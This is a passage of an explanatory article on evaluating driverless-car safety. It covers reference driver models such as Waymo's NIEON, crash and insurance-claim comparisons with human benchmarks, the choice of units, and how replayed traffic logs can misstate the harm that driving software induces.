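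*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the second reference driver, the fuzzy safety model, as braking gently and early when a situation starts to look risky. It can therefore avoid some crashes that a purely reactive driver would not, and those crashes then count as preventable. The result also depends on how testers describe the scenarios in numbers. For example, if the car that cuts in always keeps a constant speed, the test leaves out cases in which it also brakes.

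Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has developed a stricter reference called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). NIEON is a simulated driver who is never tired, drunk or distracted by a phone. By Waymo's own figures, reported in 2022, its system avoided 75% of the collisions in simulations of past fatal crashes, and NIEON avoided 62.5%.

Any system would have passed if the reference had been the actual drivers, because all of them had crashed. Using NIEON as the reference makes the test informative, but the two percentages don't establish whether the every-run claim is true. They are consistent with Waymo's system avoiding every crash that NIEON avoided, but also with it crashing in up to 25% of the cases where NIEON would not have.

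### Comparing crash rates

Crash statistics from the road don't require a driver model. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues, over 7.1 million driverless miles. The rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. In a later comparison over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

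The choice of human benchmark matters here too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports insurance-claim results over 25.3 million miles, from work that Waymo took part in.

| Reference | Reduction in property-damage claims | Reduction in injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

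Waymo's cars pass easily against both baselines, but a system with a smaller reduction in claims might not. Waymo's rate of property-damage claims was 0.12 times that of human-driven cars in general and 0.14 times that of recent human-driven cars, so the recent cars had about 14% fewer claims than human-driven cars in general (0.12/0.14 ≈ 0.86). An automated car with 10% fewer claims than human-driven cars in general would be safer than the average car on the road but less safe than the new car its buyer might otherwise have chosen.

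The choice of unit can change which controller appears safer. Some safety targets use crashes per kilometre, while EU regulation 2022/1426 uses crashes per hour to avoid the influence of speed. For example, if an automated shuttle had 2 crashes per million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h, and human drivers had 1.5 at 50 km/h, the shuttle would have 60 crashes per million hours and the human drivers 75. The shuttle would be worse per kilometre but better per hour. For a passenger travelling a fixed distance, the figure per kilometre is the relevant one.

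Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if no one had died on Waymo's miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate.

All these figures are evidence only about the total-harm claim. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, using reports from every company that files them with the American regulator. This comparison needs no mileage data, but without mileage it can't show whether any type of crash has become more or less frequent. It is better suited to finding which types to examine more closely in simulation.

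### Why replayed traffic misleads

Developers often test new driving software on their large logs of real driving. In the simplest test, the software drives a simulated car while everyone else moves exactly as recorded. This is the replay interpretation of "the same environment" discussed earlier, and in traffic it can make the software look more or less harmful than it is.

Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 20 metres per second, with another car 40 metres behind at the same speed. The new software detects a hazard and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. In the replay, the car behind repeats its logged motion and hits the simulated car after about 4.5 seconds. A real driver who reacted within 1.5 seconds and braked equally hard would have stopped at least 10 metres short. The replay would count the collision as induced harm, although the software did nothing wrong.

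A replay can also hide induced harm. In another log, the recorded car cuts in and the driver behind brakes hard to make room. The new software cuts in one second later, but the replayed driver still brakes at the recorded moment, before the simulated car has begun to move over. The gap is therefore wider than it would be in reality, and a manoeuvre that might have caused a crash looks safe.

Aviation analysts face the same problem, because many recorded aircraft were already responding to TCAS. Before building the European encounter model, they removed the effect of TCAS advice from the recorded flight paths wherever the data showed that a crew had received it. Otherwise the reference case, flight without TCAS, would have included manoeuvres that TCAS had caused.

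For cars, the alternative is to simulate drivers who react. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator with fully dynamic traffic, which the researchers used to test the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system. They gave the software perfect information about its surroundings and ran about 6,000 episodes. It crashed 0.00416 times per mile, around 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver. Small errors in the simulated drivers are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

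When two systems are close, such errors can change the result. In the braking example, the new software induces a crash if the simulated driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, but not if the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and stops in time. The analyst should therefore run the comparison with a realistic range of reaction times and report how much the induced harm changes.
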